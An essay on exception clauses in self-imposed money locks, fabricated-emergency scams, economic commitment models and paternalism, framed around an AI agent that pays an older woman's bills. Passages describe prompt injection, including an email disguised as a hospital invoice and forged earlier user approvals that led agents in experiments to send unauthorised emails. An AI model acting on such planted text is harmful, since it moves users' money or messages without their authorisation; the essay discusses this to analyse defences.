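# Fabricated emergencies and the exceptions in protections people set for themselves

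## Locks people set on their own money, and why they allow exceptions

A precommitment is a restriction a person sets on their own future choices because they expect one of them to go wrong. A lock is a precommitment on money or account access, such as a cap on transfers, a waiting period before large payments, or a part of the balance that nobody can move online. Most locks have an exception clause, which sets when and how the owner may lift the lock early. Lifting it, in whole or in part, is called a release.

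People make exceptions largely for emergencies, so a scammer who wants the money has a reason to invent an emergency. The scammer may try to deceive the owner, the bank or, now, an AI agent, a system that acts for a user, for example by making payments under standing instructions. A fraud analyst at the research firm Javelin Strategy warned in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Holiday Scammers Are On The Hunt* that such agents can already make purchases for consumers, who bear the losses when something goes wrong.

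### Odysseus and the Money Lock

Economists usually call such locks "commitment devices". In *Commitment Devices*, Bryan, Karlan and Nelson (2009) define one as any arrangement a person enters into to make their own future plans easier to fulfil. They find growing evidence that people want these arrangements and that they can change behaviour.

The stock illustration is much older and comes from Homer's *Odyssey* (here in A. T. Murray's 1919 translation). The goddess Circe warns Odysseus about the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. Odysseus wants to hear it anyway, so he plugs his crew's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast, and orders them to add more rope if he begs them to let him go. He does beg, signalling with his brows, and two of the crew get up and tighten the ropes. The crew untie him once the ship is out of earshot.

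Odysseus can do nothing to free himself while the Sirens sing, because his crew ties him tighter if he begs for release. They untie him only once the ship is out of earshot, and the Sirens cannot change the ship's position by singing.

Banks in Singapore offer a similar modern protection called Money Lock. *Money Lock feature*, from the government guide MoneySense, gives the example of a customer with $5,000 who needs $1,000 for regular expenses and locks the other $4,000. A thief with the customer's login details can then take at most $1,000. To unlock the rest, the customer may have to visit a branch or a cash machine, depending on the bank. From the age of 55, members of the country's Central Provident Fund, which holds retirement savings, can likewise switch off online withdrawals. Switching them on again requires extra identity checks and a 12-hour wait.

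### Why a lock without an exception fails its owner

Odysseus could do without an exception clause because his danger was brief and he knew in advance what it would be. Even so, if he had seen a rock ahead while he was tied up, the crew would have dismissed his signals as an effect of the song.

A lock on retirement savings may last for years, and in that time the saver or a relative may fall ill. The economist Thomas Schelling discussed this kind of problem in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* (1982), where he considered whether the law should let people bind themselves. He imagines people who asked to lose their driving licences and now need to drive, and people who asked to be confined and now need to get out. Someone who arranged to forfeit money for smoking might learn that they are terminally ill and may as well smoke. He concludes that such commitments would need release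 procedures that nobody could abuse to undo the original commitment.

The Singapore locks involve the same trade-off between protection and access on a small scale. Customers of the bank UOB can release locked money only in person at one of its cash machines in Singapore, so the bank advises travellers to leave enough unlocked before they go. That advice works for a hotel bill, but it helps much less if someone breaks a hip abroad with nearly all their savings locked. Another bank, OCBC, lets customers who live overseas request a release through a secured mailbox in its app. This is easier for them, but it means a release no longer requires someone to stand at a machine with a card and a PIN. Without any such route, cautious people would presumably lock less of their money, so the lock would protect less of it.

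So there has to be an exception, and it becomes the easiest part of the lock to attack because it opens in response to a claim, while the rest stays closed whatever anyone says. The exception also has to open quickly for a frightened person who may have few documents. A liar can imitate all of this, and haste and missing paperwork do not expose the lie because real emergencies are rushed and poorly documented too.

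### Weak will and false belief

Schelling writes about people whose preferences change. His typical case is a traveller who knows that the late film will tempt him, and who asks for a hotel room without a television to guard against his own later choice. A lock on savings can serve the same purpose, for instance when its owner gambles. But it can also protect against a third party who deceives the owner, and in that case the owner's preferences may not have changed. A grandmother who empties her account because a scammer falsely told her that her grandson needs surgery is mistaken about a fact, but she is acting on a preference she has held since he was born.

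Odysseus is a slightly misleading guide here. The Sirens are a third party, and they do try to persuade him, calling him by name and promising that he will leave a wiser man. But Circe has warned him about the heap of bones around them, so he knows the danger when his will gives way and he asks to be released. The victim of a fabricated emergency has had no such warning.

Remedies for impulse do not always work against false beliefs. Schelling suggests that when someone bound by their own wish screams to get out, somebody should find out why. If the person wants cigarettes, the authorities can ignore the screaming. But the grandmother, if asked, will sincerely describe a medical emergency in detail. Delay, which Schelling calls the law's chief protection against rash decisions, works on impulses because they pass. A false belief can survive a 48-hour wait, so the wait helps only if something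 corrects the belief in the meantime, such as a phone call to the grandson.

Scammers work to prevent that call. In the family-emergency or "grandparent" scam, a caller demands money while pretending to be a relative in trouble, or a lawyer, police officer or doctor dealing with the relative. According to the US Federal Trade Commission's *Examples of Family Emergency Scams*, the caller insists on urgency and secrecy and asks for payment in a form that is hard to reverse, such as a wire transfer, cryptocurrency or gift cards. *Grandparent Scams Take Advantage of Your Love for Your Family*, from AARP, the American organisation for older people, adds that callers often stay on the line while the victim fetches the money. One father it describes saw through a $9,000 bail story only after the calls stopped and he had time to think.

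Scammers have long invented emergencies, but they can now use AI to manufacture evidence for them, according to ConsumerAffairs' *That panicked call from a loved one could be AI*, a summary of a US Senate hearing. Callers can clone a relative's voice from a short recording, and in November 2026 the FTC warned that they can also fake the relative's appearance on a video call, as ConsumerAffairs' *AI is making financial scams harder to spot* reports.

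The amount people lose this way is hard to estimate. Victims reported losing just over $5 million to voice-cloned "distress scams" in 2025, according to FBI figures in PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025*. By comparison, Americans aged 60 and over reported losing roughly $3 billion to fraud of every kind that year, according to FTC figures in Cohen's *FTC says a scammer posing as a grandchild may use a cloned*. But many victims never report their losses, and the $5 million leaves out other invented emergencies, such as calls from people who pose as fraud investigators and tell victims to move their savings to a "safe" account.

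### Four routes to the money

The most direct way to get locked money released is to persuade the user to request it, as the family-emergency scam does. She passes every identity check because she is the account holder, and she wants the payment to go through, so stronger passwords don't help. The result is an authorised scam payment, which the account holder makes herself because she has been deceived.

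An attacker can also bypass the user and persuade the bank or the AI agent directly. Most American banks and brokerages verify a customer by date of birth, the last four digits of a Social Security number and a current address, according to Fox News' *Grandparents are identity theft's biggest payday*, and a single data breach exposed those details for more than 25 million people. Some thieves instead trick the victim into installing an app that gives them control of the phone. Trust Bank hinders these thieves by requiring a physical card as well as the app to unlock money, and its 12-hour wait gives a customer under pressure some time, according to Techgoondu's *As scams rise in Singapore, Trust Bank makes it harder to transfer* (2025). An AI agent may also be open to prompt injection, in which text from a third party leads it to do something its user did not authorise. An email disguised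 as a hospital invoice could contain such text, and the user might never see it.

A carer or nephew whom the user trusts can also invent an emergency. They know her real diagnoses and her doctor's name, and nobody is surprised when they say she needs money for treatment. *AI is accelerating elder fraud. Their kids are reckoning with the fallout*, by Mitchell, describes a paid caregiver who used an older woman's identity to take out loans and credit cards. It also mentions a widow whose adult children must now approve every transfer she makes, after scammers took more than $7,000 from her. The arrangement makes her much harder to rob by telephone, but her savings now depend on her children's honesty and on whether they can recognise a clone of her voice.

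The last route is to take money the lock does not cover, such as the $1,000 left for daily expenses in the Money Lock example. Credit is often the larger gap, because a lock on savings does not stop anyone from borrowing in the owner's name, and she may not learn of a new account until it appears on her credit report. One attack can use several routes at once, so the caregiver's loans belong here as well. If the lock applies only to transfers, it also does not cover gift cards bought in a shop or cash handed to a courier at the door.

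### "Except in a medical emergency"

Suppose a 76-year-old woman has an AI agent that pays her bills. She tells it to wait 48 hours before sending more than $1,000 to a new payee, "except in a medical emergency". The instruction is sensible, and most people would think they understood it.

Read literally, the rule leaves nearly everything about the exception open. She did not say whose emergency counts, so it might be hers alone, or her grandson's, or that of a man she has been writing to online for three months. She did not say who decides that an emergency exists, so a phone call she describes to the agent might be enough, or an email the agent reads itself. She set no upper limit on the exception, so once it applies, the agent could send $60,000 as freely as $1,500. She also did not say who should receive the money, so a hospital's billing office would qualify, and so would a private account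 that supposedly belongs to a surgeon. Even the ordinary part of the rule is unclear, since three payments of $900 to the same stranger in one afternoon might each count as under the cap.

She presumably wants the wait so that there is time to discover that a new payee is not what it seems, and the exception so that the wait never keeps anyone from getting urgent care. The exception would then cover treatment that somebody needs within the 48 hours, but not last month's bill. If the hospital asks for a $3,000 deposit, the agent should release only $3,000 and pay it to the hospital. The agent should also confirm the story through a channel that the person making the claim did not supply and does not control. The FTC similarly advises families to call the relative who is supposedly in trouble on a number they already know is right.

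The agent cannot work out from the instruction's purpose alone whether she would want the exception to cover a neighbour, or what to do when a foreign clinic really does want a wire transfer to an unfamiliar account. She could easily answer those questions on the day she gives the instruction. If the agent asks her a year later, while someone is crying on the other line, the scammer's story will shape her answers.

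Limiting the exception to medical emergencies doesn't keep out much fraud either. It would exclude requests for bail money, a common pretext, but scammers can easily change their scripts, and AARP already lists the threat that a relative will go without medical help as a tactic. If a victim tells the caller "it won't send it for two days unless it's medical," the caller learns to claim a medical emergency.

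The agent can lift the lock for an emergency that is not real (a false release) or keep it closed in a real one (a false refusal). If it sends $9,000 to a man posing as a hospital cashier, the owner will probably not get the money back. If her sister is in a clinic that will not operate without a deposit, and the agent holds the payment for two days, the sister could die, or there could be only an awkward hour while someone finds a credit card. Neither error is always worse. Schelling, writing about a patient who alternately begs to live and to die, says that whoever must decide has to assess how probable and how severe each error is.

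The agent's decision is hard because a deceived user and a user in a real emergency may send it identical messages. If the message is all the agent has, believing users more readily means fewer false refusals but more false releases, and being stricter has the opposite effect.

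## What formal models say about exceptions that can be faked

Economists have modeled this trade-off for people who fear their own temptation rather than someone else's lies. *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) examines what limits a saver should set on access to her savings if she expects to be tempted to spend them and to learn, after setting the limits, how badly she needs the money.

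The model has two periods. The saver spends c in the first and lives on what remains, k, in the second. Between planning and spending she learns her need, a number θ (theta) that averages 1. The higher it is, the more a dollar spent now is worth to her. When she plans, she wants to maximise the expected value of θU(c) + W(k), where U and W measure what she gets out of spending now and later. When the time comes to spend, she instead maximises θU(c) + βW(k), where β (beta) is at most 1. The lower β is, the less she cares about later and the stronger the temptation to spend now. Her need θ is the same in both expressions, so her planning and spending selves disagree only about how much the future matters.

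The planning self would like a rule that allows more spending when need is high, but only the spending self can observe the need. Amador and colleagues point out that if an outsider could verify the need, a contract could tie spending to it and the temptation problem would disappear. Since no outsider can, the planning self can only remove options in advance.

Suppose she has $10,000, her satisfaction from spending is logarithmic in both periods, and β is 0.8. At an average need (θ = 1), the planning self wants to spend $5,000 now and the spending self wants to spend about $5,560. Suppose her greatest possible need is θ = 1.5, at which the planning self would want to spend $6,000. The spending self wants to spend that much when θ is only 1.2, because 1.2 divided by 0.8 is 1.5. Above 1.2, the spending self wants to spend more than the planning self would at any possible need. So a rule that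 she must keep at least $4,000 blocks only spending that she would never have approved in advance.

The paper's main result is that the best lock includes a savings minimum like the one in the example, but somewhat higher. Everyone whose need exceeds some threshold gets the same amount. Under a condition that many common distributions of needs meet, the best lock consists only of this minimum, and the saver can choose freely above it. If the condition fails, no simple minimum is best. The stronger the temptation, the higher the minimum should be. Ambrus and Egorov (2013), in *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*, corrected two of the results, showing that the best arrangement can also destroy some of the saver's money, as a withdrawal penalty does, even when her need is greatest.

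A saver can create the minimum by putting part of her wealth into an asset she can't sell until the second period. Singapore's Money Lock works in much the same way, but the lock in the model has no exception clause. The saver's only flexibility comes from the money she leaves outside it, so if her need turns out to be very large, she can't meet it in full.

### A need that is sincere but false

The saver in this model may be weak-willed, but she is never wrong about θ, her need for the money. A grandmother who wrongly believes her grandson needs surgery may well have a β of 1, but she is mistaken about θ. When β is 1, the two selves agree about everything, so the best choice in the model is to have no lock. That is bad advice for someone who may get a call from a scammer, and it follows from the assumption that she knows her own needs.

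To allow for deception, one can separate her believed need, which the spending self acts on, from her actual need, which is what the planning self cares about. If β equals 1 in the example above, a scammer who raises her believed need from 1 to 1.5 gets her to spend $6,000 rather than $5,000. She would have approved of that in advance if the story were true, but it is false, so the extra $1,000 goes to the scammer and buys her nothing.

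The scammer also chooses the story. The savings minimum works by blocking requests that no real need could justify, but a competent scammer will invent a need that the owner would have thought well worth paying for. The minimum still limits how much he can take, but it no longer separates the requests she would endorse from the ones she would not.

So a lock can be worth having even for a perfectly patient person, if an outsider stands to gain from her flexibility. *On the Optimality of Mental Accounting* (Burgh, Melo and Shum, 2026) derives a similar result for ordinary shopping, with a consumer who has no self-control problem but faces sellers with market power. If she commits to spend exactly b dollars on a category, she buys b/p units at price p. The seller takes in b dollars whatever he charges, so he gains nothing by raising the price. If she instead rebalances her budget whenever prices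 change, and the categories are complements (she wants them together), his revenue keeps rising with his price, towards her entire income.

A scammer who sets the price of a grandson's bail is in a similar position to the seller in the model, although the seller delivers a real good and the buyer knows what it is. In both cases, how much the outsider takes depends on how far the other person's spending responds to him, and a fixed limit caps that response. But a rigid budget can also leave money idle in one category while something more valuable goes unfunded in another, which for a lock on savings is a false refusal.

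### Paying for a check

Halac and Yared (2016), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification*, add an exception clause by letting the planner pay for an audit that reveals the person's true need. If audits are cheap enough, the best rule is what they call a threshold with an escape clause. The person spends freely up to the threshold, and beyond it can request an audit and receive the amount her true need warrants. Auditing everybody is never best, however little an audit costs.

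When audits are more expensive, it is sometimes best to audit only middling requests and let larger ones through unaudited, but the planner must then commit to payments she knows are too high. If she can't, the threshold with an escape clause is best whenever auditing is worthwhile at all. Beshkar and Bond (2017), in *Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements*, describe world trade rules in the same terms. Governments can set any tariff below a negotiated cap, but must verify their circumstances to go above it.

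The audit in Halac and Yared's model deters false claims. Anyone who made one would certainly be discovered and punished, so every request that reaches the auditor is true. But a deceived owner has no reason to hold back, because she expects the audit to prove her right. The scammer who made up her story has little reason to hold back either, since the punishment would fall on the owner. False claims therefore keep arriving, and the audit has to catch each one.

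Real checks miss some fabricated emergencies. Halac and Yared discuss imperfect audits only briefly. They conjecture that their results hold if the audits are accurate enough, and that very inaccurate audits amount to burning money, since they cost something and reveal almost nothing. A much simpler calculation can show how the required accuracy depends on the stakes.

### A release rule

Suppose that a share q of all requests for release rest on a fabricated emergency. Each false release costs the owner L and each false refusal costs her H, while correct decisions cost nothing. An agent that releases the money every time then costs her qL per request on average, and an agent that always refuses costs her (1 − q)H. Immediate release beats refusal only if

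(1 − q)H > qL.

Equivalently, q must be below H/(H + L). If a false release does eight times as much damage as a false refusal, the agent should release at once only when there are more than eight genuine requests for every fake.

With the invented figures q = 0.3, H = $5,000 and L = $40,000, releasing every time costs 0.3 × $40,000 = $12,000 per request, and refusing every time costs 0.7 × $5,000 = $3,500. Refusing is much cheaper, even though seven requests in ten are honest. Releasing would be cheaper only if H exceeded about $17,100, which it might for an operation that can't wait.

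Because q is the share of requests that are based on false emergencies, it can be as high as 0.3 even when few owners are deceived. If, among 10,000 owners, 70 have a real emergency in a given year and 30 fall for a false one, then 30 of the 100 requests are based on false emergencies and q is 0.3.

Suppose the agent checks each story before paying, which catches 80% of the fakes but delays each genuine case at a cost of $500. The missed fakes cost an average of 0.3 × 0.2 × $40,000 = $2,400 per request, and the delay adds 0.7 × $500 = $350. The total is $2,750, which is less than the cost of refusal.

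If scammers coach their victims and the check catches only 50% of fakes, the total rises to $6,350, and the owner would be better off with an agent that always refused. The check has to catch about 74% of fakes to be worth having. In general, the detection rate must exceed 1 − (1 − q)(H − k)/(qL), where k is now the cost of the delay. A mediocre check can do more harm than allowing no exception, because it gives the agent a reason to pay.

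With 80% detection, the check is worthwhile only if waiting costs a genuine case no more than about $1,570. The calculations so far also assume that the check never rejects an honest request. If it wrongly rejects one genuine request in ten, the total rises by $350 to $3,100, and the check loses nearly half of its advantage over plain refusal.

Limiting the size of the release changes the total cost more than anything else. Suppose the agent can release at most $5,000 in an emergency, and this is enough to meet the need. A false release then costs $5,000 rather than $40,000, and with 80% detection the total cost is $650.

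| Policy | Cost from fabricated requests | Cost from genuine requests | Total per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always release | $12,000 | $0 | $12,000 |
| Always refuse | $0 | $3,500 | $3,500 |
| Check that catches 80% | $2,400 | $350 | $2,750 |
| Check that catches 50% | $6,000 | $350 | $6,350 |
| $5,000 cap, no check | $1,500 | $0 | $1,500 |
| $5,000 cap, check that catches 80% | $300 | $350 | $650 |
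| $5,000 cap, check that catches 50% | $750 | $350 | $1,100 |

In this example, a capped exception with no check does better than an uncapped one with a check that catches 80% of fakes. The cap also makes the quality of the check matter less. If detection falls from 80% to 50%, the owner loses an extra $450 per request with the cap, compared with $3,600 without it.

The cap has to apply to the total amount released, since eight releases of $5,000 add up to the same $40,000. It also has to be high enough to cover what people need. If a fifth of genuine emergencies require more than $5,000 and a partial payment is useless to the people facing them, turning those people away adds $700 to the cost, raising it from $650 to $1,350. That is still lower than the cost of any uncapped policy in the table, but the people with the largest real emergencies bear all of the increase.

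### Scammers respond to the rule

The calculation treats q and the detection rate as fixed, but both depend partly on what scammers do, and scammers adapt.

Suppose that out of 100 requests, 60 are genuine medical emergencies and 10 are genuine requests for bail. The other 30 are fake, 27 of them for bail and 3 for medical emergencies. The agent finds from its records that about 5% of medical requests and 73% of bail requests are false. With the same costs as before, releasing the money at once makes sense when less than about 11% of requests are false. So the agent releases money for medical emergencies and refuses it for bail, at an average cost of $1,700 per request, which is much lower than if it refused everyone or paid everyone.

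Once fakers learn that the agent pays medical requests, all 30 will claim a medical emergency if they can change their story freely. The agent then pays all of them and still turns away the 10 people who really need bail, at a cost of $12,500 per request. Releasing money to everyone would have cost slightly less. If the agent responds by refusing medical requests too, the cost returns to $3,500 per request, but genuine patients get nothing.

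Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, study a general form of this kind of cycle. Their examples include borrowers who act to raise their credit scores and website owners who tailor their sites to search engines. The decision-maker sees a person's natural behaviour plus some gaming. People differ in how good they are at gaming, and they do more of it the more the decision depends on the data. A naive decision-maker estimates how well the data predict the truth and weights them accordingly. People adapt, which makes the estimate inaccurate, so she estimates again. She may eventually settle on a weight that fits the data people produce in response to it.

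Frankel and Kartik prove that she can do better by committing to a lower weight than the one the process settles at. In their illustration, the naive weight is 1 and the process settles at 0.7, but the best weight is, say, 0.6. At 0.6 people game less, so the data become more trustworthy and would seem to justify a weight of 0.75, but she has to keep it at 0.6.

An agent that guards savings would face the same temptation. If mentioning a hospital does little to open the lock, few scammers will do it, and a review of last year's requests will find that people who mention hospitals are remarkably honest. The agent should not conclude that it can trust the word more. The model can't be used to calculate how much less weight the word should get, since it covers only rules in which the decision rises linearly with the data, and it treats errors in both directions as equally bad. But the advice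 to give the word less weight probably still applies.

Frankel and Kartik note that a signal people can game can still reveal who deserves more if the deserving can produce it more easily than others, as in Michael Spence's classic model of signalling. The model in *Score-based mechanisms* (2024) rests on a related distinction between claims about one's needs, which anyone can misstate freely, and evidence such as a disability certificate, which is hard to falsify. If the owner or her bank publishes a criterion based on claims, scammers learn what to say. A criterion that requires hard-to-falsify evidence can remain useful after publication, provided that a forgery costs more than it is likely to earn.

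A scammer's expected gain from a forgery depends partly on how much money the exception releases. If a check catches 80% of fakes, a scammer who asks for $40,000 can expect $8,000 per attempt, so he would still profit after spending a few hundred dollars on false hospital papers. With a $5,000 cap, he can expect only $1,000. The cap therefore reduces the loss from each false release and allows weaker evidence requirements to deter him. Cheap voice cloning makes deterrence harder by lowering the cost of an attempt.

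The detection rate tends to fall for similar reasons. If the agent always asks the same questions, scammers learn which answers their victims should give. They also abandon the stories that fail, so the fakes that remain are the ones the check is worst at catching. An 80% rate from last year's records is probably too high for this year. In the example, a drop of more than about six points would make the uncapped check worse than refusing everyone.

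One possible response is to randomize the rule so that it is harder to exploit. Jia (2026), in *Random Cap*, considers a planner who delegates a spending decision to someone who has better information but tends to spend too much. The planner knows the average need but not how needs vary around it, and wants the rule with the best worst case. Each fixed cap has its own worst-case pattern of needs. A planner who draws the cap at random, announces it and lets the person spend freely below it can get a strictly better worst case than with any fixed cap. In *Delegation without Priors* (2026), the best random rule has a default action and sometimes a range of larger ones with random limits, and it never offers a small increase over the default. The planner can run it in two steps, with a request for discretion first and a separate approval afterwards. A drawback of using a random cap for a lock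 on savings is that an owner in real trouble might draw a low one.

Jia also proves a bleaker result for a case closer to fraud, in which an adversary decides what the person learns about her own need. The worst he can do in the model is tell her nothing, which makes her discretion worthless. The planner can guarantee herself no more than she would get by fixing the amount in advance to suit the average need. A cap at that amount gives an equally good guarantee, so she can at least leave some freedom below it.

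However, the person in Jia's model draws correct conclusions from whatever she learns. An adversary can keep her ignorant, but he can't make her believe something false, whereas a scammer can. A low cap would still limit what a scammer takes, because he wants her to spend more and the cap stops her at the same point whether or not she has been deceived. A generous cap would protect her much less.

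### Two situations that look the same

In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue that there is a limit to how well an agent can protect itself by judging each request more carefully. In their experiments, forged context led agents to send emails that no user had authorised.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian start from contextual integrity, a theory of privacy which holds that whether it is appropriate to share information depends on who sends it, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is, and under what conditions the sender may share it. They apply the same test to an agent's actions. An attacker can lie about any of these facts, for instance by forging an earlier message in which the user gave her approval. He can instead mislead the agent about what would serve the user, for instance by claiming that she will lose an important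 client if nobody replies. In each case the action would be right if the claim were true, so an agent that rejects every such claim will also reject the true ones.

The formal version needs only two possible states of the world. In the first, the user's sister is in a clinic that wants a $9,000 deposit, and paying is right. In the second, a scammer has invented the clinic, and paying is wrong. After running every check it can, the agent has some verified evidence and some claims it could not verify. Together these make up its observation, which is everything it has to go on: the messages, its memory of the user and the results of the checks. If the scammer can make the same claims as a real clinic without contradicting anything the agent has verified, the agent's observation is identical in the two states.

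The agent's policy can depend only on what the agent observes, so if a real clinic and a fake one look the same, the agent pays each with the same probability, p. It wrongly pays the fake clinic with probability p and wrongly blocks payment to the real one with probability 1 − p. These error probabilities add up to 1, so at least one of them is a half or more. For example, an agent that always pays never fails the sister but always pays the scammer, and one that tosses a coin gets each case wrong half the time.

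The proof also applies to people, so a bank clerk with the same information would face the same bound. Greater intelligence doesn't help when the observations are identical, but it can help a good deal when they differ in some small way that a less capable agent would miss.

The theorem counts errors but not their costs, which the release rule supplies. If a share q of the requests that look like this are false, the expected cost is qpL + (1 − q)(1 − p)H. This is linear in p, so either always paying or never paying minimizes it, and paying at random can't do better. With the earlier figures, the lowest expected cost is $3,500 per request. The agent can reduce that only by learning something that isn't in the message, putting less money at risk, or making refusal less harmful, perhaps by helping the owner meet the need in some other way.

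The paper's title is stronger than its theorem. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say they have not shown that such a pair of states exists in every deployment, and they acknowledge that better verification can remove a pair. They do argue informally that fully autonomous agents will meet more and more of these pairs, because attackers can invent endless new contexts while each check covers only some of them. This argument is persuasive for an assistant that handles all of someone's email, but less so for a lock on savings, where the agent only has to decide whether this payee is owed this money for this emergency.

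Suppose the agent looks up the clinic's number itself and asks the billing office about the deposit. If the scammer invented the clinic or the patient, the call will expose the lie, and the agent can then tell the two states apart. To prevent this, the scammer would have to control the clinic's telephone line.

Other fabricated emergencies still look the same as real ones after the agent checks. If the agent asks the user's nephew to confirm the story, he will confirm it whether the emergency is real or he made it up. A check also has to fit the time available, and a foreign clinic's billing office may not answer at three in the morning. The theorem also assumes that somebody has already decided which payments are right. If the user never said whether the exception covers a neighbour's operation, the agent can verify every detail of the operation and still not know whether to pay.

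## Whether a deceived user's request should lift the lock

Suppose the 76-year-old woman who told her agent to wait 48 hours, "except in a medical emergency", now asks it to send $9,000 to a surgeon it has never paid. A man has phoned to say that her grandson needs an operation tonight. She is mentally competent, believes the man, and wants the money sent. The agent tells her it suspects fraud. She replies that she has read about such scams and that this isn't one.

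The agent should check the story first. But some checks are inconclusive, and then the agent has to follow either the user's judgement or its own. Most of the relevant philosophy is about bridges, drugs and mental illness, and not all of it applies to a bank transfer.

### The unsafe bridge

The best-known argument for stopping her comes from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), which holds that society may advise and persuade a person whose conduct affects only himself, but may not compel him. Mill nevertheless allows a passer-by to seize a person and turn him back if he is about to cross a bridge known to be unsafe and there is no time to warn him. This hardly infringes his liberty, which consists in doing what he desires, and "he does not desire to fall into the river". The woman likewise wants to pay a surgeon, not a thief. If the surgeon doesn't exist, an agent that holds the $9,000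 isn't stopping her from doing anything she wants to do.

Mill would let a passer-by stop the man only if someone had established that the bridge was unsafe. If harm is possible but not certain, the passer-by should warn the man and let him go, because only he can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk. Mill makes an exception for children, the delirious, and people too excited or absorbed to reflect. A caller who stays on the line describing an injured boy is trying to produce that kind of excitement, but a scammer who spends months winning someone's trust may not need it.

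The agent seldom knows that an emergency is false. In the invented figures used earlier, three requests in ten rested on a false emergency, so an agent that refused them all would turn away seven people with real emergencies for every three it protected. But Mill's reason for letting the traveller decide whether to cross the bridge applies to only part of the user's decision. She alone can judge what the operation is worth to her, but a stranger with a telephone may be better able to find out whether her grandson is in a clinic at all.

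Feinberg makes a similar division in *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*. To judge whether a risk is reasonable, he asks how likely and how serious the harm is, how likely the person is to achieve their goal, how much the goal matters to them, and whether there is a safer way to reach it. He calls the goal's value to the person the intimately personal factor. The agent may have more information than the woman about whether this payment will buy an operation, or whether she could pay a hospital's billing office instead, but it has no special knowledge of what her grandson means to her.

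Feinberg uses the bridge example to develop what philosophers now call soft paternalism. It permits the state to stop people from harming themselves only when their choice is substantially nonvoluntary, or for as long as it takes to find out whether it is. Voluntariness comes in degrees, and misinformation lowers it. A man who sprinkles arsenic on his eggs because he believes it is salt hasn't chosen to eat arsenic, so stopping him doesn't override his choice. Feinberg adds that the state should examine only whether the choice is the person's own, not whether it is wise, and that the person must be able to rebut the presumption that it is nonvoluntary.

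A payment to a fake surgeon is a lot like the arsenic case, except that someone profits from the mistake. Mill counts fraud among the things society may step in to prevent, so stopping the payment may be theft prevention rather than paternalism. But that argument depends on there being a thief, and if the agent is mistaken, it has obstructed only the woman and her grandson.

### A changed mind and a deceived one

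The woman still wants what she wanted when she made the rule, unlike Odysseus at the mast. She and the agent disagree only about whether there is an emergency.

*Binding the Self* (2023) offers a test that distinguishes being deceived, as she was, from changing one's mind. Under this test, a person's earlier will has authority over her later one only insofar as it better expresses values she still holds. If the woman now finds waiting periods a nuisance and would rather run the risk, the values behind the lock have changed and the lock should go. If she has only believed a false story, she still loves her grandson and doesn't want to enrich a thief, and her old instruction serves those values better than "send it now" does.

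A rough way to apply the test is to ask what the user would want if she knew the truth. The answer is obvious in the fake surgeon case, but less so when a user has spent a year sending money to a man she met online. If she learned that his photographs were stolen, she might be horrified, or she might say that he has been good company and she wants to keep helping him. An agent shouldn't assume she would give the answer her children would prefer.

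The same reasoning supports reading her exception as covering only real emergencies, not ones she mistakenly believes are real. If "except in a medical emergency" meant "unless I think there is one", any convincing story would end the wait and defeat its purpose. But she never authorised the agent to decide which emergencies are real. If she most feared arguing with a machine while a child lay in hospital, she may have meant that her word would be enough.

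### Why the earlier self should win

In *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) describes often asking graduate students how the shipmates were supposed to know which Ulysses to trust. Schelling has no confident answer to that question. He opens his lectures with a film of *Moby Dick* in which Captain Ahab begs the sailors holding him down not to let the blacksmith cauterise the stump of his leg. Schelling first thought this was an easy case, because in Ahab's place he would thank the sailors afterwards. Then he noticed that he was saying so with no hot iron coming towards him, and that later gratitude doesn't prove the sailors were right. He sees the same bias in his views about getting up in the morning, because he only writes about it when he is awake.

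The woman made her rule when nobody she loved was in hospital, and she may have underrated how hard it would be to wait two days. She may not have been calm when she made it, either. *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it* (Elster, 2003) discusses the traditional view that people precommit while calm to prevent decisions they would make while emotional. But someone who locks her account the week after a neighbour loses everything could be emotional when she does it.

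Schelling describes American law as mostly favouring the present self. Nobody can make a binding contract with themselves, because they could always release themselves from the promise. He asks whether he could have his bank refuse a cheque from his "impostor" self unless that self passed a diagnostic test, and concludes that he could only in very exceptional cases, usually by proving mental incompetence. Singapore's Money Lock now gives customers a slightly similar protection, although it tests whether they will go to a cash machine rather than who they really are.

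If the lock is only the woman's promise to herself, she can waive it, and the agent has no standing to object. This is a good argument for letting her abolish the rule, but it has less force when she says "this is an emergency", because then she is relying on the rule's own exception. If the agent declines and she says, "Fine, cancel the rule," she is waiving it, but because of the same false story. Unless cancellations also have to wait, the lock won't protect her from anyone who thinks of suggesting that she cancel it.

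It also matters whose idea the lock was. In *Ulysses Unbound*, Elster (2000) retreats from his earlier view that constitutions are essentially acts of self-binding. The historian Jens Arup Seip had told him that people in politics never try to bind themselves, only others. Elster finds this too stark but closer to the truth than his old view, and points out that Ulysses also constrained others by putting wax in the rowers' ears. His change of mind concerns constitutions, so it doesn't count against a lock that someone chose for herself. But a son concerned about his inheritance may have proposed the 48-hour rule and typed it in. The objection that most troubles Schelling is that others will coerce people into "voluntary" restrictions. If the rule was really the son's, the agent can't defend a refusal by appealing to the woman's earlier wishes.

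The reasons for a rule can stop applying, even if she chose the rule herself. *How should we treat our future selves?* argues that a later self has a right to an "open present", in which she can act on her own principles. If the woman decides at 80 to give most of her savings away, this right is a reason to let her, and the agent shouldn't treat her generosity as a symptom. The right is a much weaker reason to let her pay the man posing as a surgeon, since paying him doesn't advance any principle she holds.

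### Directives for psychiatric crises

Psychiatry has a long-running debate about whether to refuse people what they want now because they earlier asked to be refused. In a Ulysses contract, also called a self-binding directive, a patient who is well consents to compulsory treatment in a future episode, even if they refuse it then. *Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder* (Gergel and Owen, 2015) describes P, a 48-year-old former electrician who has been in hospital about twenty times. During one manic episode he lost everything in his flat, including the bed. He wants doctors to admit him at the first signs, which for him include fast speech and talk about philosophical questions, even if he still seems to have some control.

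Gergel and Owen propose that such signs should trigger an assessment of P's capacity, meaning his ability to make decisions about treatment. The directive would bind him only if he had lost capacity, and he could revoke it whenever he had capacity. The test suits mania well, since 97% of patients admitted with mania in one study they cite had impaired capacity.

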